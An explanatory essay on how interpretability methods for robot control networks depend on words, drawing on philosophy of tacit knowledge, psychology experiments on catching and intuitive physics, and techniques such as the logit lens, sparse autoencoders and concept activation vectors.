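# Interpreting neural network skills that have no words

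## What does it mean to read a network through words?

Interpretability research studies which quantities a trained neural network computes from its input and how those quantities lead to its output. The field has developed mostly through work on language models, and many of its methods describe what they find in words. For example, a researcher may report that an internal variable stands for "French" or "slow", or ask a second language model to describe the variable in a sentence. But neural networks now also move robot arms and predict video, and much of what they must compute to do this, such as how hard a fingertip is pressing, doesn't correspond to a word.

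When a wet cup begins to slip in a robot hand, the fingers may tighten and keep it from falling. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) defines slip as relative motion between object and robot where the two touch. An engineer who sees the fingers tighten wants to know what inside the network made them do so.

Some systems are easy to read. *SlipSense* (2026) describes a learned slip detector with a fixed response: when the detector fires, the fingers move inward until the object is secure. In 100 trials, people pulled at ten objects new to the system. The hand kept hold 95 times, and its force peaked about 50 milliseconds after detection. An engineer can check one output to see whether the detector fired. Most learned policies have no such output. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) notes that classical controllers typically reduced touch to a few interpretable variables, whereas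 newer policies learn directly from rich touch data. In these newer policies, whatever represents the slip is somewhere in the numbers between sensor and motor.

### Features as directions

At every layer, the network produces a list of numbers, called the activation, for each position in its input (a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction, or a part of the coming movement). In OpenVLA, an open robot policy that many studies examine, this list has 4,096 entries at each of 32 layers, according to *ROCKET* (2026). OpenVLA is a transformer, so each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to that vector instead of overwriting the results of earlier layers.

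Single entries rarely mean anything a person could name, so the engineer will usually fail to find one among the 4,096 that jumps whenever a cup slips. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sets out the usual working assumption that a feature of the input corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the engineer takes the activation *h* and a vector *u* of length one that points along the feature's direction, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products.

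Directions also explain why the entries look muddled. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more features than that if it lets their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active at strength 1, it also produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the others, and a network that sets negative values to zero removes this error. When two are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as few features are active at a time, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same condition for the general case. *Toy Models of Superposition* found such triangles in very small trained networks, but left open how much of this carries over to large ones.

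A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations, and Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, write it down in its standard form. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of strengths α₁, α₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

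x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …). The squared term penalises differences between the copy x̂ and the original x, while the λ term penalises every active feature, which keeps the code sparse. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used a dictionary of 32,768 features for OpenVLA's 4,096-number activations, with about 64 features active at once. Training uses no labels, so the features have no names at first.

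An engineer using a linear probe starts with a chosen quantity, such as the reading of a slip sensor, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* predicts it. This is a little more complicated in a robot than in a language model, because the engineer often needs to know how the quantity will change, and that depends on how the robot moves. For example, the force on the cup half a second from now depends on what the fingers do in the meantime. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the measuring direction vary with the planned movement. If λ(x) is the network's representation of the physical state *x*, and **u** is a candidate movement, the method looks for a direction γ(**u**) whose product with λ(x) gives the quantity's value after that movement, and an ordinary probe is the special case with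 no movement.

Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. In the simplest form, the engineer replaces *h* with *h + αu* while the policy runs, and watches what the hand does. If the hand now squeezes a cup that is sitting still, the direction *u* affects the grip.

Researchers need to watch the policy in a closed-loop rollout, a full attempt at the task in which every action changes what the policy sees next, so small errors compound. Jin and colleagues trained an autoencoder that reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations at OpenVLA's layer 16. Yet when they ran the policy on the reproduced activations, its success rate fell from 68% to zero.

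### How a robot policy is built

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA begins as a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. Its developers then train it on recorded robot movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) is the plainest example. A vision encoder turns the camera image into vectors, a small projector maps these into the input space of a language model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters), and the language model outputs the action as if it were text. Each action has seven dimensions, and each dimension is divided into 256 bins. Llama's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units, reserved only 100 slots for new tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 tokens it used least. The output is formally a string of vocabulary items, but these 256 tokens now stand for numbers and have no meaning in English.

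The π0.5 model, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) introduced in *π0.5*, works differently at the end. Its vision-language backbone first writes a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". A separate and smaller set of weights, the action expert, then produces the movement itself as a stretch of continuous values. It does so by flow matching: it starts from random noise and follows a learned velocity, step by step, until the noise has become a trajectory. So π0.5 has a verbal output for *what* to do next and none at all for *how* to move. (During the first stage of training it did use action tokens; the continuous expert came later.)

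Neither model has a sense of touch in its original form. *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds touch to π0.5, producing a network in which the cup case could realistically occur. Touch readings go through a frozen, pretrained encoder into a new "tactile expert", which the action expert draws on at every layer. If a slip makes this hand tighten, the touch signal reaches the motors without ever entering the vision-language backbone, the only part of the network that has a vocabulary. *TouchWorld* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does feed touch to the language side, as images, but leaves fast corrections to a small additional network that adjusts the planned movement using recent touch and joint readings. Speed is a practical reason for this split. OpenVLA produces about six actions per second, or one every 170 milliseconds, and the SlipSense hand reached its peak force in less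 than a third of that time.

Most interpretability studies of VLAs run their rollouts in simulation, on a benchmark named *LIBERO* (2023). It has 130 tabletop tasks, but the usual test uses 40 of them, with 50 starting positions each. Recent policies score close to the maximum. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% success on LIBERO and 82.5%, for the same model, on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of 10,030 variants with changes to conditions such as lighting, camera angles and starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation. An interpretability study of a policy that has memorised its tasks may find features of the memorised episodes and reveal little about movement in general.

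### Four ways to lack a word

A *word-anchored* method is an interpretability method whose result is a word, a verbal label or a sentence. Examples include projecting an internal vector onto a model's vocabulary, and having a person look at the moments when a feature is active and write down what those moments share. Ahmed and colleagues use a stricter variant. They fix a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped", and name a feature only if one of the concepts holds almost every time the feature is active. Only named features enter their failure monitor, so if the list had contained nothing about slipping, they would have left out even a feature that reliably tracked it.

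People often say that such a feature "has no word". The phrase covers at least four situations.

Sometimes a word exists but is too coarse. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found groups of neurons in OpenVLA that they could label "slow" and "fast" from the vocabulary items these neurons favour. Activating the "fast" group moved the arm about 28% further, on average, than activating the "slow" one. The labels therefore get the direction of the difference right, but they don't give a speed or distinguish an arm that moves slowly throughout from one that brakes just before contact. Verbs are also coarse, because language determines which variations of a movement count as the same action (*Lost in Reconstruction*, 2026). *Physical Words* (2026) finds that policies that reason in language before acting struggle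 to express fine-grained dynamics. A coarse label is still worth keeping in these cases, alongside a measurement.

Some quantities have a scientific name and a unit, but no token in the model stands for them. One example is the shear force at a fingertip. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* distinguishes the grip force, which presses into the surface, from the shear force, which runs along it and keeps the object from sliding. The largest load a grip can hold equals the grip force times the coefficient of static friction. If a cup pulls down with 3 newtons, the hand needs 6 newtons of grip at a coefficient of 0.5, and 10 if water lowers the coefficient to 0.3. A network that holds wet cups well has to track something close to this relationship, but a list of the tokens it favours is unlikely to show it. Researchers can instead measure the force with an instrument and train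 a probe to predict it.

People also have skills that they cannot put into words. *Biomimetic Strategies of Slip Sensing, Perception, and Protection in Prosthetic Hand Grasp* explains that when an object slips in a human hand, the fastest response is a subconscious spinal reflex, and deliberate correction comes only afterwards. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, people tightened their grip when the surface became more slippery even though the object had not moved, apparently because their skin had registered tiny partial slips inside the contact area. Asking the participants what rule they followed would have been little use, and so would asking them to label a network's features for it. Researchers have to record what people do and compare the network with the recording. Physiologists do have terms for parts of this skill, so someone who measures a skill can sometimes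 describe it even when the person performing it cannot.

Finally, a network may have features for which no human has a concept. For the cup, any example has to be hypothetical, but a network might combine vibration, the lag of a finger joint and the time since first contact into one variable that predicts slips better than any quantity in a mechanics textbook. Researchers would have no sensor readings to train a probe on, because nobody would have thought of measuring that variable. They would need a tool that proposes features without being told what to look for. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders in this way, to discover unknowns. Researchers would then have to describe the new feature by when it is active and what it changes, and perhaps coin a term for it.

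### Present, used, understood

The engineer's question about the cup combines three questions: whether the network contains information about the slip, whether the network uses that information, and whether a person can understand it.

A network may not represent contact even when the hand it controls tightens at the right moment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can leave an object's mass, friction and contact state uncertain. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* that sight cannot tell a robot whether its grasp is slipping. A policy without touch may have tightened because the people who demonstrated the task always tightened at that stage of the lift. Probes can help to rule this out. Han and colleagues froze the weights of a touch encoder and trained probes on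 it that were slightly more complex than linear ones. The probes recovered fingertip force to within 0.81 newtons, on sensors with a range of 30 newtons.

A successful probe does not show that the policy acts on what the probe found. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a case where it did not. The grounding, meaning the link between instruction and scene, was over 99% decodable, but the fault lay later, in the pathway that produces the action. Yang and colleagues provide a cruder illustration using touch. On six simulated contact tasks, they measured an average success rate of 46.3% for π0.5 without touch. A rival design that added touch, with no pretraining on touch data, reached 45.2%, while their own reached 77.5%. Supplying touch readings therefore did not ensure that a policy benefited from them. These success rates cannot show which internal feature caused the difference.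 To find out, the engineer has to steer a feature and check whether the grip changes accordingly in a rollout.

Someone can control a network or label its features without understanding it. A direction may reliably control the grip even though nobody can say what it stands for, and a convincing label may be attached to a feature that the policy ignores. Passing Ahmed and colleagues' test shows only that a feature is on when the named concept is true, so for features that stand for a decision, they also force the feature on and check that the robot does what the name predicts. Understanding also doesn't have to be expressed in words. If the activation along a direction rises and falls with measured shear force across many cups and surfaces, an engineer can learn more from a graph of the two than from the label "slipping".

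## How much of a human skill can people put into words?

People who tighten their grip on a slippery object usually can't say what made them do it, but it would be odd to deny that they know how to hold things. Philosophers have argued for more than seventy years about what kind of knowledge this is, and psychologists have measured how well people can report it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

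The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the question its modern form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that knowing *how* to swim is a different kind of knowledge from knowing *that* Turin is in Italy, and is closer to an ability. His opponents, whom he called intellectualists, held that knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts about it.

Ryle argued that this view leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version from three premises:

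1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
2. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, a person must contemplate that fact.

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist in knowing facts. If it did, a swimmer would first have to contemplate a fact about swimming. But contemplating is also something the swimmer does, so the swimmer would need to know how to contemplate, which would mean contemplating a second fact, then a third, and so on, and nobody could ever start swimming.

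Critics usually reject the premise about contemplation instead. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person turns a knob and pushes a door without thinking that this will open it, though they know that it will. So the regress refutes the idea that skilled people recite facts to themselves before acting, but a skill might still consist of facts that they don't recite.

Ryle also adapts an argument from Lewis Carroll that doesn't mention contemplation. A student accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts that too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. More statements won't help, because the student can't use the ones already accepted. An intellectualist can reply that someone who can't use an "if" sentence hasn't understood it, but then understanding a fact depends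 partly on being able to do something with it.

### What the cyclist cannot tell

In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who became a philosopher, writes that a cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and go on cycling happily. Yet cycling consists of coordinated muscular acts, so the cyclist must in some sense know how to perform them. Polanyi concluded that people know things they cannot put into words.

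Polanyi explained this by where people direct their attention. A blind man exploring a path with a stick relies on the jerks against his palm, but he attends to the objects at the far end of the stick. Polanyi called the man's awareness of the jerks *subsidiary* and his awareness of the objects *focal*. If the man attended to the jerks themselves, he would lose track of the path. To answer a question about the details of a skill, people therefore have to attend to something they normally only rely on, and doing so during the performance can spoil it.

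Polanyi allowed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But a learner who has mastered each act must still discover how to coordinate them, which the instructions leave out. He also distinguished what people cannot tell from what they cannot feel. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling their body but couldn't state the principles by which they balance. By contrast, people in an experiment Polanyi cited learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel.

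In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it goes unstated. *Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, and balance and grip are mostly of this kind. A cyclist can't say how they balance and couldn't use an explanation if they had one, but a scientist could in principle work it out. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, where a rider must know what drivers and pedestrians expect of one another. These conventions vary from place to place and keep changing. Collins thinks people can learn them only by living among those who follow them, and that nobody knows how to write them out in full.

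### Is a skill a set of facts after all?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the intellectualist view in 2001 with an argument from grammar:

1. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same structure as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". In both, an embedded question follows "knows".
2. Mary knows where to find the newspaper if she knows a fact that answers the question, for example that the station kiosk sells it.
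3. "How" works in the same way as "where". Mary therefore knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim.

Some languages fit this pattern badly. Russian has a verb for knowing how, *umet'*, that never takes an embedded question or a that-clause. In the best-known objection, an instructor points to someone swimming and tells a non-swimmer at the poolside, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The non-swimmer correctly believes this but might still drown if they fell in.

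Stanley and Williamson reply that the non-swimmer lacks a *practical mode of presentation*. A person can think of the same way of swimming in different manners, much as one can see the same shape as a square or as a diamond, and only the swimmer thinks of it in the practical manner. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this doesn't solve the problem, and other critics suspect that the phrase assumes the know-how it should explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing a practical mode of presentation to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a system can already execute. Anyone who represents swimming in this way can swim. If Pavese is right, Stanley and Williamson's view is closer to Ryle's, since the fact that the swimmer knows then includes a component that only a person with the ability can grasp.

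None of this implies that people can describe their skills. Stanley himself gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his moves and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer knows that this is true, but a listener who couldn't see him would learn almost nothing from the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other intellectualists say outright that practical concepts need not be expressible in words.

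The most famous evidence against intellectualism comes from a patient known as H.M. Surgeons had removed his hippocampus and neighbouring tissue to treat epilepsy, and afterwards he could form no new memories of facts or events. Yet Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that he got better over ten trials at tracing a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror. Many researchers concluded that the brain stores motor skills separately from facts.

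Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer dispute this in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013). At the start of each trial, H.M. couldn't perform the task intentionally until someone told him again what it was. They argue that his skill combined knowledge of facts with a motor component that improved with practice. H.M. is only one patient, but on either reading he needed to be told what to do every time. The instructions don't explain his improvement, because they were no better on the last trial than on the first.

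### Pointing at a shade, pointing at a movement

Philosophers of perception have a related dispute about whether experience contains more detail than a person's concepts can capture. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. This is the *fineness-of-grain* argument, which Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, extends to shapes, pitches and stretches of time. A listener can distinguish a tone from many others without being able to identify it, and can hear a silence of fixed length as the familiar pause before a computer's start-up sound or as two beats of rest in a Haydn quartet. Such an experience represents the world correctly or incorrectly, so it has content. Peacocke calls that content *nonconceptual* if the person lacks the concepts needed to specify it.

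John McDowell replied that people do have concepts this fine, because they can look at a sample and think "that shade". He added that the phrase expresses a concept only if the person can recognise the shade for at least a short time after the sample has gone.

Sean Kelly uses this condition to argue against McDowell in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001). His example is someone who can always tell two similar greens apart when they lie side by side. But when shown one of them ten times and asked whether it is the green that was on the left, this person says yes five times and no five times. They perceive the difference but can't re-identify the shade, so by McDowell's standard they lack the concept. Kelly thinks this regularly happens to people choosing paint. A defender of McDowell could reply that the person has only one experience, of a difference between the greens, and Kelly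 admits he isn't sure how to answer.

Many parts of a skilled movement are harder to point at than a paint chip because they don't stay still. When people catch a ball, their eyes make quick jumps to a point ahead of it, each lasting a fraction of a second, but the catchers believe they were tracking the ball the whole time. They cannot think "that jump" because they didn't notice one, and by the time anyone tells them about it, the jump is over. McDowell could fairly answer that his claim is about conscious experience, which doesn't include unnoticed eye movements, but that would mean pointing cannot capture everything that goes into a catch.

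Pointing works better for movements that people do notice. Peacocke's example is a spectator who watches a Balinese dancer and thinks "That's beautiful", meaning the gesture. The spectator meets McDowell's condition if they could recognise the gesture in a replay and tell it from a slightly slower one. Even then, the phrase "that gesture" would mean little to anyone who hadn't seen it.

### What catchers say about catching

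Catching is a good skill to test because researchers have a well-supported account of the signal that controls it, and people could report that signal. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied balls thrown straight towards the catcher. In these throws, the signal is α, the angle of the catcher's gaze above the horizontal as their eyes follow the ball.

A simple case shows how α behaves. Suppose the ball starts at eye height, moves forward at a constant speed *v* and reaches the eye after time *T*, with no air resistance. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the ball's height above the eye at time *t* is ½*g*·*t*(*T* − *t*), and its remaining horizontal distance is *v*(*T* − *t*). Dividing height by distance gives

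tan α = *g*·*t* / (2*v*)

The tangent grows at a constant rate, so the angle of the catcher's gaze keeps rising, ever more slowly, until the catch, even though the ball falls for half of its flight. The gaze rises and then drops if the ball is going to land short, and its rise speeds up if the ball is going overhead. People who run to catch a ball adjust their speed so that the angle keeps rising at a decreasing rate. This account explains 99% of the variance in the data that Reed and colleagues cite.

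In the first experiment of a study on catching, researchers asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would know whether to move forwards or backwards to catch a ball. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, and he was wrong about how catchers use the angle. The others either credited "experience" or said they went by the highest point of the ball's flight. Fielders can't be using the highest point, because they start running before the ball reaches it, and nothing in their view marks the moment when it does.

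Perhaps these players had never thought about their gaze. The researchers therefore explained the angle to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. For a ball caught at eye level, the students averaged 28% accuracy, compared with up to 98% for other throws. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were about as confident in these answers as in their correct ones, and the better players were no more accurate. Three judges scored the answers and agreed only weakly (a Kendall's W of 0.21, where 1 is full agreement), so the gap between the throws is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

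The last experiment made reporting as easy as possible. Nine students caught balls thrown from eight metres while paying attention to their gaze. After each flight of about one second, they chose among seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved, and a video recording showed its actual movement. For the catch closest to eye level, one student chose the correct description, "up at a decreasing rate". Six chose "up and then remaining constant", and two chose "up and then dramatically down at the last moment".

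The final rise may have been too slow to notice, in which case six of the answers were nearly right. Reed and colleagues argue that catchers' visual systems must detect this change, because in earlier work catchers controlled it at even steeper angles. That is good evidence that catchers use the change, though they may never become conscious of it. The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute with McDowell, because nobody replayed the gaze movement to see whether the students could recognise it. If they could, it didn't help most of them choose the right English sentence.

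### The ball in the curved tube

People also describe the motion of objects wrongly, and education doesn't reliably prevent this. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. In one problem, a ball shoots out of a curved tube, seen from above. With no sideways force on it, the ball travels in a straight line, but many students drew a path that kept curving. Over half of the students showed striking misconceptions about motion, including many who had taken physics courses. McCloskey and others compared the error to the medieval theory of impetus, which held that a moving object carries a force that keeps it on its course.

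Later studies raised doubts about whether people hold such a theory. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* (Jennings and Davies, 2017) reviews a study in which the same drawing was presented as a garden hose. People correctly predicted that the water would come out straight, but still got the ball wrong. This suggests that people answer partly from remembered scenes. *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986) reports that preschool children did as well as college students, while school-aged children made more errors.

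Jennings and Davies then compared drawing with catching. Of 24 students who drew the path, 62.5% got it wrong. Another 23, who looked at a real spiral tube and chose among six printed paths, did even worse. The 22 who reached out to catch a real ball were the most accurate. However, the researchers scored the groups differently. They counted a drawing as wrong if it curved, and a catch as right if the knuckle of the index finger came within an inch of the ball's true line.

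The mistaken belief does sometimes affect people's movements. In an earlier experiment by McCloskey and Kohl, participants had to push a puck through a slightly curved channel that it could cross in a straight line, and 25% acted as if a curved push would help. The belief may have affected this task more than catching a ball because people have to plan a push in advance, whereas they can respond to what they see while catching.

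### Missing, coarse and false reports

A report of a skill can fail in three ways. It is *missing* when a player can explain the skill only as "experience". If a catcher's gaze kept rising slightly, the report is *coarse* when the catcher says it went "up and then remaining constant", and *false* when the catcher says it went down. A missing report does little harm, because the researcher knows to take measurements instead. A false report is more dangerous, because people gave their wrong answers as confidently as their right ones.

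Even a correct report may not come from the knowledge that guides the movement. Reed and colleagues suspect that people imagine the flight from the side and assume that their gaze follows the ball's path. This happens to give the right answer for a ball that lands short. The theory does not influence how fielders run, and if they ran so as to make their gaze rise and fall, they would never catch a ball.

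A network can also follow the rule without it being stated anywhere. Peter McLeod and a colleague built a small neural network that received the angle of gaze and produced an acceleration forwards or backwards. They kept the variants that came closest to the ball and recombined them, and after about 50 generations the network reliably arrived where the ball came down. By measuring how it ran, the researchers found that its angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate, as it does in people.

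## Where do current interpretability methods depend on words?

Peter McLeod and a colleague could work out their catching network's rule by measuring how it ran. Language models are far larger, and researchers can seldom tell from a model's behaviour which internal variables produced it. They therefore study the model's activations, mostly with methods that give results in words. Some of these methods use words only to label a feature the researcher has already found, and the researcher could omit the label, but others use a vocabulary or an English sentence to find the feature.

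### Scoring every token

A language model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. It does this with the unembedding, a matrix *W* that has one row per token. To get the score of token *t* for a vector *h*, the model multiplies row *t* by *h*, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

score(*t*) = *W*ₜ · *h*

The model normally applies this matrix only to its final vector. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies it to activations from earlier layers, as if the network ended there, and produces a short list of the tokens with the highest scores. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses the top 30, a common choice. If "Paris" leads the list halfway through the network, the researcher concludes that the activation already favours that answer.

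The same projection works on a network's weights. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used it to read feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of every transformer. Such a layer compares the incoming vector *x* with a set of fixed vectors called keys. Each comparison gives a strength *mᵢ* = *f*(*x* · *kᵢ*), where *f* is a simple non-linear function. The layer then adds up its value vectors, weighted by these strengths:

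FFN(*x*) = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …

The layer adds this sum to the residual stream. Apart from a normalisation step, which the researchers found made little difference, each value vector therefore changes the score of token *t* by *mᵢ*(*W*ₜ · *vᵢ*). The term *W*ₜ · *vᵢ* doesn't depend on the input, so a researcher can use it to rank the whole vocabulary for a value vector without running the model.

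Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens for each of 280 value vectors from two language models, GPT-2 and WikiLM, and noted any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another included "kg", "yards" and "pounds". Patterns covered 55% of the top tokens in WikiLM and 37% in GPT-2. When the students annotated lists from random vectors, the figures were 23% and 16%, so people evidently find some patterns in lists that mean nothing. Patterns of meaning were especially rare in the random lists, covering 4% of the tokens for GPT-2, compared with 25% in the real lists. Researchers also used the real lists to choose ten value vectors to strengthen, which cut GPT-2's toxic output by almost half.

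Projection suits a language model because everything a layer adds to the residual stream can affect the final scores. Häon and colleagues used it on a robot policy, where that reason only partly applies.

### A list for every direction

A projection always returns a ranked list, whether or not the vector has anything to do with the tokens on it. A model with three dimensions and four tokens is enough to show this. Suppose that the third dimension carries the shear force at a fingertip, and that each token's row has a small leftover value there:

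| Token | Row of the unembedding | Score for *a* = (2, 0, 0) | Score for *b* = (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (1, 0, 0.1) | 2 | 0.2 |
| fast | (−1, 0, 0.2) | −2 | 0.4 |
| cup | (0, 1, 0.3) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tuesday | (0, −1, 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 |

The list for *a* correctly starts with "slow". The list for *b* starts with "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with the force. If the force points the other way, the vector becomes (0, 0, −2), the order reverses and "slow" comes first. An engineer would probably dismiss "Tuesday" as a label for the force but accept "slow", although both come from the same leftover values.

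The scores can provide a warning when they are converted into probabilities. "Slow" gets 78% for *a*, but "Tuesday" gets only 33% for *b*, not far above the 25% that each of four tokens would get if all four scored equally. However, the warning disappears if the vector is longer. For (0, 0, 20), "Tuesday" gets 86%. A list that shows only the tokens hides the difference whatever the vector's length.

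*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and probes, roughly, as each having a fixed inventory and being unable to articulate a concept that the inventory doesn't span. That limit doesn't apply to *b*, because the four tokens span the whole three-dimensional space. Adding the rows for "slow" and "fast" and multiplying by 6.67 gives *b*, and so does adding the rows for "cup" and "Tuesday" and multiplying by 2.86. Both recipes are correct, but the engineer learns nothing about force from either.

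Real vocabularies also have far more tokens than the model has dimensions. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, and WikiLM has 267,744 tokens and 1,024 dimensions. With this many tokens, their vectors normally span the entire space, so a researcher who kept all 50,257 of a vector's scores could calculate the vector from them. Many different vectors share the same top 30 tokens, however, so a short list can't identify a force direction.

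### Labels that come after the search

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without words. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that its training loss would be just as low if nobody could interpret the directions it found. A person or a language model names a feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what those inputs have in common.

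Researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling of GPT-2's neurons in 2023, and others later extended the method to sparse autoencoders. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. A language model summarises the texts that activate a feature, then uses only that summary to predict whether the feature is active on texts it hasn't seen. Labels for an autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.78, where 1 is a perfect score. Across their tests, Ye and colleagues found that the ordinary value vectors of feed-forward layers scored in a similar range, so much of this readability existed before any autoencoder was trained.

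A good score means the label predicts when the feature is active on text like the test text. It doesn't show whether the feature responds to what the label describes or to something that usually occurs alongside it, as Šekrst and Geld note, citing the OpenAI researchers. Suppose a feature in the network of a touch-sensing hand responds to vibration. If slipping objects caused most of the vibration in the recordings, a labeller would call the feature "slip", and the label would predict the feature's activity well in new recordings of the same kind. It would fail when the hand picked up a running electric toothbrush, which vibrates without slipping.

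A researcher can still measure an unlabeled feature or steer with it, but the feature will be left out of any workflow that sorts features by name, such as Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor or a search for all features related to contact.

### What a feature changes

Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly describe what turns the feature on, but people often assume they also describe what it does. The best-known example, recounted in Grindrod's *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), encourages this assumption. Researchers found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's model Claude and strengthened it until Claude would only talk about the bridge.

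In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how often features work like words. For each feature, they ran Gemma-2-2B with and without it on many inputs where it was active, and subtracted one set of token scores from the other for each input. If a feature worked like a word, removing it would change the scores in the same direction every time, but few features behaved this way.

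The researchers distinguish *value-like* features, which are tied to fixed information, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the input supplies. In one of their tasks, a prompt contains a run of random words followed by "enlarged". When the run appears again, the model has to produce "enlarged". The answer in the next prompt is a different random word, so a feature that supports this copying has no fixed set of tokens to promote. Its effects were widely scattered. Value-like features, such as those connected with the country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though these also usually covered several directions.

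For a pointer-like feature, a description of the operation ("repeat what followed last time") fits every case, while a list of triggering words is close to useless. Hoang and colleagues also cite Arad and others, who distinguished *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on its output. A researcher who selects features by their triggers can miss the ones that produce the effect of interest.

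Clear triggers don't guarantee a strong effect either. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 features that were active for particular names, in a task where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The more selective a feature was for its name, the less removing it tended to matter (a correlation of −0.56). The model was still correct on 98% of the prompts after the removal of fifteen of these features at once, all of which would have received clear labels. These results come from one small model on one task.

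Skilled movement probably needs many pointer-like features. For example, a variable might tighten whichever finger is losing contact, so the finger it moves depends on the situation. Hoang and colleagues measured effects as changes in token scores, so their results still depend on a vocabulary. In a robot, a researcher could instead measure changes in joint positions or forces.

### Concepts that come before the search

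Some methods start with a concept and look for it in the network. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors* for this purpose. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras:

1. The researcher collects pictures with stripes and a set of random pictures, and records the network's activations for both.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The vector *v* that points straight across its boundary, towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
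3. For each zebra picture, the researcher calculates how much the zebra score would change if the activation moved slightly along *v*. This is the gradient of the score multiplied by *v*.

The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. A linear probe uses only the first two steps, often with a measured quantity in place of the two groups of pictures.

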